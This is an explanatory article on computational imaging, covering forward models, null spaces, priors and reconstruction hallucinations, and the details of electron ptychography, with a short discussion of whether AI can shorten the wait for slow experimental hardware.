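# Computational imaging that turns existing hardware into new instruments

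## What a software-defined instrument is and why slow hardware matters

Computational imaging calculates pictures from measurements that need not look anything like the object. An ordinary camera needs very little calculation, because its lens sends the light from each point of a scene to a matching point on the film or chip, so the detector records the picture itself. For most of the history of photography, getting a better picture meant using a better lens. An MRI scanner has no lens. It records radio signals from the hydrogen in a patient's body, and nobody could recognise a knee in the recorded numbers, so a computer has to calculate the picture from them.

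A software-defined instrument gains a new ability mainly from how its users collect and process data, with little new hardware. Ptychography gets finer detail out of an electron or X-ray microscope by moving a beam over overlapping patches of a specimen and computing the image from the scattered waves. Single-molecule localization microscopy uses a fluorescence microscope to locate glowing molecules one at a time, then plots them far more sharply than the lens could show them. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio dishes on several continents, and its astronomers use the recordings to compute an image of the gas around a black hole. In learned MRI reconstruction, the scanner skips some measurements to shorten the scan, and a neural network trained on earlier scans makes up for the missing data. The Event Horizon Telescope fits the label less well than some of the others because it also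 needed new electronics at its sites.

Computational imaging was in use before it had a name. X-ray tomography and MRI, both from the 1970s, relied on computed images from the start, and imaging radar did so even earlier, according to a history of the field by Karl, Fowler and colleagues. In 1984 four optics researchers chose the term "image-gathering system" over "image-forming system", because no recognisable image might exist until the software had run. *Computational Optical Sensing and Imaging at 25* (Mait, 2026) recounts that choice and describes an early success from 1995, a camera with one specially shaped optical element that blurred near and far objects almost equally, so a single digital filter could sharpen them all. The field held its first dedicated meeting in Albuquerque in November 2001.

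### One equation for four instruments

The same line of algebra describes all of these machines:

y = A(x) + noise

Here x is the object and y is the data. A is the forward model, the equation that predicts what the detector would record for a known object. The noise term covers random disturbances in the measurement and, in practice, any errors in how A describes the machine. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) puts 57 reconstruction tasks from six sciences into this form, including black-hole imaging, ptychography, MRI and the mapping of rock layers from seismic waves.

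The meanings of the symbols vary from case to case. In the table, phase is a wave's position in its cycle, and spatial frequency is how finely a pattern repeats across an image.

| | x, the object | A, the forward model | y, the data | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope specimen (ptychography) | How much each point of the specimen weakens and delays a wave passing through it | The beam crosses one patch, spreads out on its way to the detector and arrives as intensity only; the same happens at every patch | A stack of diffraction patterns, one per beam position | Random arrival of electrons or photons |
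| Labelled cell | Positions and brightness of fluorescent molecules attached to some structure in the cell | The lens blurs each glowing molecule into a spot, and the camera divides the spot into pixels | Thousands of frames, each with a few molecules alight | Random arrival of photons, background glow, camera electronics |
| Black hole | Brightness of each point in a tiny patch of sky | Each pair of telescopes picks out one spatial frequency; the air and electronics at each site distort it | One strength and one phase per pair of telescopes at each moment | Thermal noise in the receivers |
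| Patient (MRI) | Strength of the signal from each point in a slice of the body | Each receiving coil weights the slice by its own sensitivity, and the scanner samples some spatial frequencies of the result | A list of spatial-frequency values for each coil | Thermal noise from the body and the coils |

The MRI row shows how such a description becomes something a programmer can use. *Noise is All You Need* (2025) gives the forward model for coil c as y_c = PF(S_c x) + n_c. The model first multiplies the slice x by the coil's sensitivity S_c, then takes the Fourier transform F (which splits an image into its spatial frequencies), keeps only the frequencies that the sampling mask P lets through, and adds the noise n_c.

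Working back from y to x is the inverse problem, and the resulting image is a reconstruction. Suppose an object has just two pixels and the instrument records their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. The pixels must be 7 and 3. If the instrument records only the sum, 7 and 3 fit the data, but so do 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. Changes to the object that leave the data unchanged make up the null space. Choosing among the objects that fit the data requires a prior, which is an assumption made about the object beforehand.

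Real problems differ from this one mostly in size. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million unknowns, and Karl and colleagues point out that the matrix A linking it to a similar number of measurements has about 10¹² entries. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix would fill almost nine terabytes. Builders therefore usually write A as a procedure, such as a fast Fourier transform, that computes the data any trial object would produce, rather than storing it as a table of numbers.

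There are two ways to use that procedure, and they place very different demands on the hardware. In the older way, a mathematician finds a formula that undoes A, and engineers build a machine that meets the formula's assumptions. The camera is the extreme case. Its ideal A is the identity, which changes nothing, and lens makers worked to get close to it. Hospital X-ray tomography long worked the same way. Its standard formula, filtered back-projection, assumes closely spaced X-ray views over a full half-circle, so the scanner has to supply them.

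The newer method starts from a trial image, x. The computer calculates A(x), compares the result with y, changes the image to reduce the mismatch and repeats, so it does not need a formula for undoing A. Karl and colleagues explain that A must be accurate but can be awkward to invert, so the method can handle views from only a limited range of angles, and designers can consider machines that no simple formula would suit. Engineers can then tolerate a blurred, scrambled or incomplete measurement if someone can model precisely how the instrument produced it, which shifts part of the work from building to modelling.

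### Phase, spatial frequency and the diffraction limit

Light, radio signals and fast electrons all travel as waves. Noise-cancelling headphones show how phase affects the way waves combine. They play an equally loud copy of the incoming sound, shifted in phase by half a cycle, so that crests meet troughs and the sum is close to silence.

Green light goes through some 600 trillion cycles a second, and a camera chip records only its average intensity, which is the same wherever in its cycle the wave arrives. For many specimens, the wave's position in its cycle carries the information of interest. A living cell in water absorbs hardly any light but delays the light passing through it. A cell 5 micrometres thick, with a refractive index 0.03 higher than that of water, delays green light by 0.15 micrometres, or three-tenths of a cycle, yet it is nearly invisible in a sharply focused ordinary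 image.

A detector that records only brightness can still capture information about phase when waves overlap. Two waves that would each give an intensity of 1 give 4 together if they are in step and 0 if they are half a cycle apart. In general, the intensity is 2 + 2cos φ, where φ is the phase difference. From enough overlaps, a computer can work out the phase. MRI coils and radio telescopes can record phase directly because electronics can follow a radio wave through its cycle, although the atmosphere above a telescope shifts the phase unpredictably.

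A picket fence with ten slats per metre has a spatial frequency of ten cycles per metre, and the teeth of a comb have a far higher one. Any image, however irregular, is a sum of striped patterns like these, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and sideways shift (which is also a phase, in this case of the stripes). Low spatial frequencies carry the broad light and dark areas, and high ones carry edges and texture, so an image without its high frequencies looks blurred.

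An MRI scanner measures the stripes themselves. In one dimension the value it records at spatial frequency f is

y(f) = ∫ x(s) e^(−i2πfs) ds

Each value an MRI scanner measures is equivalent to multiplying the image of the body, point by point, by a striped pattern of frequency f and adding up the results. The total is large if the anatomy contains much of that pattern. The scanner collects these values line by line in what radiologists call k-space, and the time this takes is the main reason scans are slow. A pair of radio telescopes pointed at the same source also measures one spatial frequency of the sky, with finer stripes the farther apart the dishes are.

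The diffraction limit is the finest detail that a conventional lens or dish can separate. A wave that passes through an opening spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 5 millimetres wide, that angle is about a ten-thousandth of a radian, enough to merge a car's headlights, 1.5 metres apart, into a single light at about 14 kilometres. Flaws in the eye make them merge at a shorter distance. More magnification would enlarge the blur without separating the lights.

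For a microscope, the limit is usually written as λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. With green light of 500 nanometres and a very good lens of NA 1.4, the limit is about 180 nanometres, while a typical protein is a few nanometres across. The limit exists because finer stripes in a specimen, which have a higher spatial frequency, deflect light more widely, and beyond a certain fineness the deflected light misses the lens.

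By the same rule, a telescope dish working at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres would have to be about 13,000 kilometres across, slightly more than the diameter of the Earth, to separate details 20 millionths of an arcsecond apart. An image of the nearest large black holes requires about that resolution.

### Waiting for machines

Nobody will build that dish. It is a hardware gate, meaning a physical instrument that does not yet exist and whose absence holds up a group of discoveries. The best-known gates have been in particle physics. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists discovered it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider, the ring near Geneva in which protons collide at record energies. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, counts 15 years from the collider's approval to its first operation in 2009.

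Engineering accounts for only part of such a wait. Negotiations among governments also take time, and faster thinking does little to shorten them. The US Congress cancelled a larger American collider during construction in 1993, and Canelli thinks that machine would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier. CERN, the European laboratory that built the Geneva ring, cut about 800 permanent staff to pay for the ring. In May 2026 CERN's council adopted a strategy that calls for a 91-kilometre successor, which would cost more than CERN's present budget allows.

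Slow hardware therefore matters to anyone who expects AI to speed up science. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) foresees a century of technological progress in under a decade, except in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy physics. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had already used the same field as an example in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Physicists in that field have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and superintelligent ones might do little better unless they got the next accelerator built sooner.

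Events in 2026 fit the argument. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) follows a public table of records in network mathematics, which lists the largest known networks for 126 combinations of two constraints. Between January and 7 October, mathematicians replaced records 192 times, improving 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that the log is incomplete for earlier years and cannot prove that AI caused the burst. But the search and the checking both run inside a computer, so nothing outside it slows them down. In the same year, the Large Hadron Collider stopped for an upgrade that will take four years, according to *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (Digital Journal, 2026).

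Biology has a similar delay. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents that produce hypotheses in days, but testing those hypotheses requires cell cultures, which grow no faster in a fully automated laboratory.

Amodei's informed guess, which isn't based on a count, is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or way of measuring, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He also guesses that many of these discoveries could have come years earlier because the ingredients already existed. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) classified more than three million articles from across science and found that the share mainly contributing a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. They conclude that the supply of new methods sets the pace of science. Their figures are better evidence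 of where researchers put their effort than of how much faster discoveries came, but they do suggest that a cheap way to create new instruments would be very valuable.

### Can software shorten the wait, and are its pictures right?

DeBardeleben argues that the bottleneck will last because no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. This is decisive for a collider, since there is no data to reinterpret from collisions at energies that no machine has reached. An electron microscope may be different, because its detector can already catch scattered electrons that carry finer detail than the conventional image shows, and only a way to decode them is missing. Astronomers likewise got around the need for an Earth-sized dish by using enough pairs of existing telescopes far enough apart.

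The four methods are among the strongest candidates for avoiding the wait for new machines by using better software on existing ones. Whether they do depends on what their detectors could already record and how much new equipment was added with the software.

It is also hard to check whether the resulting pictures are right. A photographer can compare a photograph with the scene, but when a reconstruction shows something that no earlier instrument could resolve, there is usually no better image to compare it with. A close fit to the data doesn't prove the image is correct, because different images can fit the same data, just as 5 and 5 fit a sum of 10 as well as 7 and 3 do. Errors in A make checking harder still. Chen and colleagues chose tasks in which a mistake in preparing the raw data, the first stage, passes undetected through the forward model and into the final image. One error they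 observed was a missing unit conversion between the sensor's readings and the numbers the algorithm expected.

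## Checking whether the data already hold the missing detail

Better reconstruction code helps only if the recorded data, or something else that the user knows, can supply the missing detail. A builder can check this before writing any of that code, because the answer depends on the forward model and the noise rather than on the algorithm. A toy instrument with two detectors and an object of three pixels is enough to show how. It records

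x₁ + x₂ = 5

x₂ + x₃ = 7

The true image is (2, 3, 4), but the user doesn't know that.

### Counting independent measurements

The overdetermination ratio is M/N, the number of independent measurements divided by the number of unknowns. Here it is 2/3, so the data cannot determine all three pixels. A third detector that recorded x₃ − x₁ would bring the number of readings to three but add no information, because subtracting the first reading from the second already gives that difference. A detector that recorded x₁ + x₃ would give a third independent measurement, and its reading of 6 would determine all three pixels.

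Miao (2025), in *Computational microscopy with coherent diffractive imaging and ptychography*, explains that a ratio of 1 can be enough for a unique image when there is no noise, but real data, which have noise and gaps, need a ratio several times larger. The two-pixel object with a sum of 10 and a difference of 4 shows why. If noise turns the 10 into 10.4, the computer returns 7.2 and 3.2 instead of 7 and 3. These values fit both readings exactly, so the error can't be detected. If the instrument also measures each pixel separately and gets 7 and 3, the best fit moves to about 7.13 and 3.13. No image now matches all four readings, so at least one of them must be wrong.

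Counting independent readings and unknowns is harder when the detector loses the phase. A specimen in the form of a thin strip of 100 points has 200 unknowns, because each point both weakens and delays the wave. *On phase retrieval via matrix completion* (2019) shows that beyond roughly twofold oversampling in each direction, finer detector pixels add only readings that follow from the ones already taken. The strip therefore yields 199 independent readings, or just under 1 per unknown. A square specimen of 100 by 100 points has 20,000 unknowns and yields 199², or 39,601, independent readings, almost 2 per unknown.

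According to *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2017), up to 2⁹⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁹) different strips of 100 points can share one set of intensities, not counting harmless changes such as shifting or mirroring the strip. For two-dimensional objects sampled twice as finely as usual in each direction, however, *Wavefront Estimation From a Single Measurement* (2025) reports that false solutions almost never exist.

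Changing the illumination can make the strip recoverable. In a noise-free simulation in *Phase Retrieval via Matrix Completion* (2011), four random masks placed in turn over a strip of 128 points gave 512 intensities for 256 unknowns, and the computed strip was practically identical to the original. The paper also proves that three suitable light patterns are generally enough. The proof links the phase of each spatial frequency to that of another, so it fails for some objects. If two separate frequencies are missing from the strip, the chain of links can break into two pieces, and no algorithm can then recover the relative phase of the two pieces from the three sets of readings alone.

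### Finding the null space

In the toy instrument, adding 1 to each outer pixel and subtracting 1 from the middle one leaves both readings unchanged, so the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1, 1). The images (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 5) and (0, 5, 2) therefore all fit the data exactly, as do countless others.

The data still determine some features of the object. The third pixel is brighter than the first by 2 in every image that fits the data, so a user can rely on that difference. A user can't tell whether the middle pixel is the brightest, because it is in (0, 5, 2) but not in (2, 3, 4). An instrument with a large null space may still be good enough for the job, so a builder should check which features of the object the null space affects.

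Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split any image into a part that the data determine and a part in the null space. The true image (2, 3, 4) splits into (1, 4, 3) and (1, −1, 1). The instrument provides the first part, and the second must come from another source.

For a simple MRI scan with one coil, the null space contains every image made up only of the spatial frequencies that the scanner skipped. Other forward models mix the object in more complicated ways, and working out the whole null space is impractical for a million-pixel image. A builder can still test one detail at a time, using a result that Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. The builder adds the detail, such as a small crack, to a plausible image and runs both versions through the forward model. If the predicted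 data differ by more than twice the largest possible noise, no reconstruction that fits the data to within the noise can invent the crack or miss it. If they differ by less, the same recording could have come from either object.

The spread of images that fit a measurement also limits accuracy. If brightness cannot be negative, the first pixel of the toy object could have any value from 0 to 5. Guessing 2.5 keeps the error to 2.5 at worst, and any other guess risks a larger one. For real images, Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of examples for the two most different images that fit the same measurement. No algorithm can have a worst-case error smaller than half the distance between those two images. However, the search needs a large collection, and it rarely found suitable examples in a public set of MRI scans.

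### Measuring how much the noise grows

An instrument can pass both of these tests and still be useless. Suppose two detectors record x₁ + x₂ = 10 and x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 10.03. The ratio is 1, the null space is empty, and the solution is x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3. If noise raises the second reading by just 0.01, to 10.04, the solution becomes x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4. Each value has changed by 1, a hundred times the error in the reading.

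This happens because the two detectors respond almost identically to a change that makes one pixel brighter and the other darker. Singular values measure this weakness. Each is the factor by which the instrument strengthens or weakens one of a set of basic patterns. If the instrument weakens a pattern to one-hundredth of its original strength, the computer has to multiply by 100 to restore it, which also multiplies the noise. Bhadra and colleagues therefore treat patterns whose singular values fall below a chosen threshold as part of a generalized null space. A noisier detector needs a higher threshold, so in practice it has a larger null space even if the forward model stays the same.

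A proof that only one image fits perfect data doesn't tell a user how to find that image or how stable it will be under noise, as Fannjiang and Strohmer (2020) stress in *The Numerics of Phase Retrieval*. Noise can also increase the number of measurements needed. For objects described by N real numbers and measured in random ways, *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging* (2014) lists 2N − 1 intensities as enough without noise, while the known guarantee of a stable answer with noise requires a number that grows as N log N.

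The Cramér–Rao bound puts a figure on the damage. It is the smallest variance, or average squared scatter, that any unbiased algorithm can achieve, where unbiased means correct on average over many repeats of the experiment. In symbols,

Var(x̂ᵢ) ≥ [I⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

where x̂ᵢ is the estimate of unknown number i, and I is the Fisher information matrix. The matrix describes how sharply the probability of the recorded data changes when the unknowns change slightly. If a small change in a pixel barely alters what the detector is likely to record, the bound for that pixel is high.

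For a pixel that sends an average of 100 photons to the detector in each exposure, the count varies by about 10 from one exposure to the next. No unbiased algorithm can estimate that average from a single exposure with a variance below 100, which is an error of about 10%. With four exposures, the bound drops to a variance of 25, or an error of about 5%.

Wei, Urbach and Coene (2020), in *The CRLB, variance, bias and Maximum likelihood in ptychography with Poisson noise*, calculated the Cramér-Rao lower bound for a simulated specimen of 70 by 70 points, which already required a matrix of 9,800 by 9,800 entries. The minimum variance in parts of the specimen that the beam lit four times was about a quarter of that in parts it lit once. Anyone repeating the calculation could be misled about areas that the beam never reached, because the standard numerical routine returned a bound of zero there,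 implying perfect knowledge, although the true bound is infinite.

The bound applies only to unbiased estimates. A program that always produces the same blank picture has no scatter, so it falls below the bound. Both algorithms that Wei and colleagues tested also fell below it when the beam contained fewer than about a million photons, because their answers had become biased. Most priors introduce bias on purpose. An image that scatters less than the bound allows may still be correct, but the data alone cannot explain its low scatter.

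Builders who want a single figure for comparing designs can use the number of bits of information about the object that the data contain. In *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024) fit a statistical model to a set of raw recordings to estimate how much the recordings vary, then subtract the variation that noise alone would cause. The method needs no reconstruction or ground truth.

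In their simplest example, Pinkard and colleagues consider whether a blurred spot comes from one bright point or from two points of half the brightness. If the data hold one full bit of information, an ideal algorithm always gets the answer right, and if they hold zero bits, it can only guess. Without noise, the data hold the full bit however close the two points are, even far below the diffraction limit. A sharper lens with enough noise can deliver less information than a blurrier one with a cleaner signal. The researchers also simulated arrays of four radio telescopes, and those that captured more information produced more accurate images of a black hole.

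But the total information in a recording can mislead when the user cares about only one feature. In a test that sorted objects into ten classes, the recordings held about 100 times the information needed for perfect sorting, yet the total did not predict which optical design would sort best.

### Taking more readings, or taking them one at a time

If the checks show that detail is missing, the safest remedy is to take more independent readings, because this requires the fewest assumptions about the object. The extra readings can also correct errors in the forward model. *An introduction to the theory of ptychographic phase retrieval methods* (Konijnenberg, 2017) describes how the overlap between neighbouring patches in ptychography provides enough redundancy to work out the beam's shape and position along with the specimen.

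Taking more readings doesn't supply the missing detail if they repeat the same measurement. Recording x₁ + x₂ a thousand times would give a very precise value of 5 for the sum but leave the null space unchanged. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that affects every reading in the same way. Extra readings take time, and with X-rays or electrons they add radiation that can damage the specimen.

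Another approach is to separate signals in time. Suppose the toy object's pixels light up in turn. With only the first pixel lit, the first detector records 2. With only the second lit, both detectors record 3, and with only the third lit, the second detector records 4. The same two detectors have now measured all three pixels. Single-molecule microscopy uses this approach for molecules whose blurred spots would merge if they glowed in the same frame.

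Each frame is then a small problem with far more camera pixels than unknowns. The method fails when neighbours light up together, because the toy detector again records 5 and a program designed to find one source will report one. It also fails when the object moves between frames, and it misses anything that never lights up.

### Assumptions about the object

A prior can fill the entire null space without extra scanning time or radiation, but the values it fills in may be wrong. Here are four reasonable rules for choosing among the non-negative images that fit the toy data.

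| Rule | Image it selects |
|---|---|
| Smallest total brightness | (0, 5, 2) |
| Smallest sum of squares | (1, 4, 3) |
| Smallest squared differences between neighbours | (2, 3, 4) |
| Smallest possible worst-case error | (2.5, 2.5, 4.5) |

Both readings, (2, 3, 4) and (0, 5, 2), fit all four images perfectly, so the user cannot tell from the data which rule to trust. With (2, 3, 4) as the truth, the rule about neighbours happens to be right, while choosing the smallest total gives a false bright spot in the middle and an empty first pixel. If the truth were (0, 5, 2), the smallest total would be right instead.

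Programmers usually build such a rule into the fit through regularization. The computer looks for the image x that minimizes

mismatch(y, A(x)) + λ · penalty(x)

The penalty is large for images that disagree with the prior, and λ sets its weight. If a single pixel reads 10, the mismatch is squared and the penalty equals the brightness, then the best value is 10 − λ/2, or 9 when λ is 2. A strong prior can therefore also distort a value the instrument measured correctly.

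An advantage of hand-written priors is that anyone can read them and ask whether they are true. A support prior assumes that the object lies inside a known outline and that everything outside is empty. Fannjiang and Strohmer note that its value often depends on how accurately the user knows the outline. A sparsity prior assumes that a few non-zero numbers can describe the object in some suitable form, as with a few stars on a black sky, but it can break a faint, even glow into separate dots. A smoothness prior assumes that neighbouring points are similar, which suppresses noise well but can also erase a thin crack.

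In a learned prior, a neural network learns from example images what such objects usually look like. It can capture regularities that nobody could write as a formula, such as the folds of a brain, but the network's exact assumptions can't be read off. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) show that a network trained on pictures of ellipses almost erased a bird and a logo added to one of the pictures. They also prove that networks can become unstable when recovering differences in or near the null space.

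Bhadra and colleagues compared both sorts of prior in simulated MRI scans with two-thirds of the data missing. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains. On new adult scans, the network kept fine structures that a hand-written penalty on changes in brightness smoothed away, and it made smaller errors in the null space. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different scanners, that advantage largely disappeared and hallucinations appeared, which are false structures that come from the prior and are not in the object. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations that look odd enough to notice from entirely plausible ones, which its evaluation could identify only by comparison with the ground truth.

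When two objects differ only in the null space, no algorithm can tell from the data which one the instrument recorded, so none can reconstruct both correctly. Iagaru and colleagues prove a version of this limit for every kind of reconstruction, hand-written or learned. To lower the limit, a builder has to either measure something new or use a true assumption to narrow the range of possible objects.

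A true assumption can make up for a lot of missing data. The same researchers shrank images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 144 and trained a network to restore them. Without noise, it restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, even though the training set contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. This worked because no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image. But some come very close, and noise too weak to matter much to the eye made the network confuse them. In one case it turned a 4 into a 9 that, when shrunk, matched the small image to within the noise.

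## Reconstructing a specimen from overlapping diffraction patterns (ptychography)

Ptychography recovers the missing phase mainly from extra measurements, with few assumptions about the specimen. A microscopist aims a narrow beam at one patch of the specimen, records the diffraction pattern (the pattern the scattered waves form on a detector), then moves the beam by less than its width and records another. Every point of the specimen therefore affects several patterns, and a computer searches for a single specimen that would produce all of them. The method works with visible light, X-rays and electrons. Walter Hoppe described the principle in 1969, but few laboratories used it before 2007.

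Rodenburg and Maiden's *Ptychography* explains that the method works with a poor lens or none. The computed image also includes the phase, so transparent objects such as living cells show up clearly. But users have to trust an algorithm, which makes many scientists uneasy.

### How moving the beam reveals the phase

If a crystal splits the beam into two waves of intensity 1 that overlap on the detector, their combined intensity is 2 + 2cos φ, where φ is their phase difference. A measured intensity of 2 means that φ is either +90° or −90°, and this pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

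The microscopist then moves the beam sideways by a quarter of the crystal's spacing, which adds a known 90° to the phase difference. If φ was +90°, the waves are now half a cycle apart and the reading drops to 0. If φ was −90°, they are now in step and the reading rises to 4. This requires a coherent beam, whose waves keep a steady phase relationship across its width; otherwise the bright and dark readings average out.

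In a specimen with no regular pattern, many such overlaps mix at every detector pixel, and the computer has to solve for all the phases together. The forward model is

I_j = |F[P(r − r_j) · O(r)]|²

I_j is the pattern recorded with the beam at position r_j. P is the beam, often called the probe, and O is the object. Each has a magnitude and a phase at every point r. Their product is the exit wave, the wave just behind the specimen. The Fourier transform F describes how the exit wave spreads on its way to the detector, and taking the squared magnitude discards the phase.

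### The reconstruction loop

A widely used algorithm is the extended ptychographic iterative engine, or ePIE, which Maiden and Rodenburg published in 2009. It goes through the patterns one at a time:

1. Guess the object (a blank sheet will often do) and the beam (from the size of the lens opening and the focus).
2. Multiply the two at one beam position to get an exit wave, ψ.
3. Apply the Fourier transform to predict the wave at the detector.
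4. Keep the predicted phases, but replace the predicted magnitudes with the measured ones.
5. Transform back to get a corrected exit wave, ψ′.
6. Use the difference between ψ′ and ψ to improve both the object and the beam.
7. Move to the next position, and repeat the whole sweep until the image stops changing.

Suppose the predicted wave at one detector pixel is 3 + 4i, which has a magnitude of 5, and the detector counted 100 electrons there. The measured magnitude is the square root of 100, or 10, so the computer doubles the predicted value to 6 + 8i, which keeps the phase at about 53°.

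For step 6, Clark and Nellist (2025), in a review of electron ptychography, give two matching formulas:

O_new = O + b · (|P| / |P|max) · P* / (|P|² + a) · (ψ′ − ψ)

P_new = P + d · (|O| / |O|max) · O* / (|O|² + c) · (ψ′ − ψ)

The star reverses a number's phase, a and c are small constants that prevent division by zero, and b and d set the size of the correction. At a point where the beam has its peak strength of 1 and the object has the value 0.8, ψ is 0.8. If the measured pattern changes ψ to 0.9, then with b = 1 and a ≈ 0, the object's value becomes 0.9. The factor |P|/|P|max makes weakly lit points change more slowly. Where the beam is half as strong, the same object value gives a ψ of 0.4. A change to 0.45 would again imply an object value of 0.9, but the factor halves the correction, so the value becomes 0.85.

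The earlier version of the algorithm updated only its estimate of the object, so it needed an accurate description of the beam. The second formula lets the computer also work out the flaws in the lens.

Nobody has proved that the loop always reaches the right answer, although Clark and Nellist find that it works well in practice. If the starting guess is poor, the loop can get stuck on a wrong image that no small change improves. Users can restart from a different guess or alternate between algorithms during a run.

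### Counting the readings and the electrons

A scan with 100 × 100 beam positions and a detector of 128 × 128 pixels produces 10,000 patterns of 16,384 readings each, or about 164 million readings. An object of 1,000 × 1,000 points has 2 million unknowns, two for each point, so there are about 82 readings per unknown (the overdetermination ratio). Treating the beam as unknown adds about 33,000 unknowns and lowers the ratio to 81, still far above the several-fold excess that noisy data require.

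This count is misleading when the exposure is weak. In *Mixed-state electron ptychography enables sub-angstrom resolution imaging with picometer precision*, Chen, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) imaged a single sheet of tungsten disulfide with as few as about 500 electrons per pattern. Even if every electron hit a different pixel, 97% of the 16,384 pixels would read zero. A zero makes a bright spot at that pixel unlikely, but it provides much less information than a precise reading. In the scan of 10,000 patterns, 500 electrons per pattern would provide only 2.5 electrons for each unknown.

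With too few electrons, the image becomes grainy and the atoms lose their shape. Microscopists measure the dose in electrons per square ångström (an ångström, or Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of most atoms). At a dose of 3,300, the finest detail in the tungsten disulfide was smaller than 0.9 Å. It grew to 1.37 Å at a dose of 790 and 1.59 Å at 375, where the lattice was still recognisable. When the number of electrons limits the resolution, the size of the finest detail is proportional to 1/√dose, so halving it takes four times as many electrons, which is more than many specimens can survive. Sheets of this kind start to lose sulfur atoms at doses above about 10,000.

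It also helped that the specimen in these low-dose images was a crystal. Blackburn, Cordoba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sub-ångström resolution ptychography in a scanning electron microscope at 20 keV* that a crystal concentrates the scattered electrons into a few spots that stand out from the noise. They expect a disordered material such as amorphous carbon to need a higher dose.

### Choosing the step size and the focus

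The overlap between neighbouring patches is 1 − s/D, where s is the step and D is the width of the beam. Blackburn and colleagues used an average step of 0.5 nanometres and a beam about 4 nanometres wide, for an overlap of 87.5%. With no overlap, each pattern would have to be solved separately, with all the ambiguities that come from losing the phase. More overlap makes the solution more reliable but requires more patterns and a longer scan.

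In an ordinary scanning microscope, the step sets the size of the image's pixels. In ptychography, the pixel size is λ/(2θ), where λ is the electrons' wavelength and θ is the widest angle at which the detector collects them, so the step can be many times larger than a pixel. Electrons at 20 keV (20,000 electronvolts) have a wavelength of 8.6 picometres. Blackburn and colleagues had to collect electrons scattered by up to 10 degrees to get pixels of 25 picometres.

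Microscopists often focus the beam slightly above or below the specimen so that it covers a wider patch and they need fewer positions. But a wider beam produces finer fringes at the detector, which can record them only if the beam is narrower than the wavelength divided by the angle that one pixel covers. For 300 keV electrons, which have a wavelength of about 2 picometres, and pixels that each cover 0.8 milliradians, the limit is 2.5 nanometres. A focused beam needs smaller steps, but it lets the microscope record a sharp conventional image at the same time.

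An evenly spaced scan can produce a false grid in the image. Let f be any pattern that repeats exactly once per step. If the computer multiplies the object by f and divides the beam by f, then at every position

[P(r − r_j) / f(r − r_j)] · [f(r) · O(r)] = P(r − r_j) · O(r)

because f has the same value at r and at r − r_j. The predicted data don't change at all, so the pattern lies in the null space. A user who sees a faint lattice with the same spacing as the scan should suspect this error. Irregular positions remove the ambiguity because no such pattern can repeat at every step. Blackburn and colleagues shifted each position by a known, pseudorandom amount of up to half a step.

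### Correcting errors in the forward model

The formula for I_j assumes a perfectly coherent beam at known positions, an undistorted detector image and a very thin specimen. Real experiments meet none of these conditions exactly, and each deviation causes a different kind of error.

**Partial coherence.** Electrons leave a source of finite size with slightly different energies, which washes out some of the contrast in the fringes. In mixed-state ptychography, the computer describes the beam as several separate beams and adds their intensities:

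I_j = Σ_m |F[P_m(r − r_j) · O(r)]|²

In Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a reconstruction with a single beam state was free of artifacts only at a step of 0.85 Å (95% overlap). At larger steps, it produced repeating structures that were not in the specimen. With two states, the image was still good at a step of 5.08 Å (72% overlap), which requires about 1/36 as many patterns to cover the same area. Even at 95% overlap, allowing for several states about doubled the resolution.

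**Position errors.** A specimen that drifts steadily during the scan appears skewed in the reconstruction, by up to a few degrees in a long recording, while irregular movements blur the atoms. Neighbouring patterns must be consistent with the same structure in the area they share, so the computer can adjust its estimates of the beam positions to improve the match. In one tungsten disulfide scan, the remaining position errors it corrected were typically 0.16 Å and at most about 0.6 Å.

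**Distorted patterns.** Blackburn and colleagues projected the diffraction patterns with a lens that stretched the outer parts of each pattern. The first reconstruction looked plausible, but the spacings between planes of gold atoms were off by up to about 15%. The researchers could estimate the distortion from this error only because they already knew the spacings in gold. They corrected the raw patterns and reconstructed the image again, and after two rounds the spacings agreed with the known values to within 0.5%.

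**Thick specimens.** Treating the specimen as a single flat object that multiplies the beam ignores how the beam spreads and scatters again inside it. This approximation works up to a thickness of roughly 1.3λ/θ², which is about 6.4 nanometres for 300 keV electrons of wavelength λ collected out to an angle θ of 0.02 radians. Multislice ptychography divides the specimen into thin layers. The computer multiplies the beam by the first layer, calculates how the beam spreads on its way to the next, and repeats this for each layer.

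Each layer adds unknowns. With 42 layers, the object of 1,000 × 1,000 points would have 84 million unknowns, and the overdetermination ratio would fall from 82 to just under 2. Chen, Jiang and colleagues used 42 layers, each 0.5 nanometres thick, for a crystal of praseodymium scandate in *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations* (2021). They found that too many layers could cause artifacts, because the beam changes so little from one layer to the next that the layers are hard to tell apart in the data. Features then leak between layers, an error called crosstalk.

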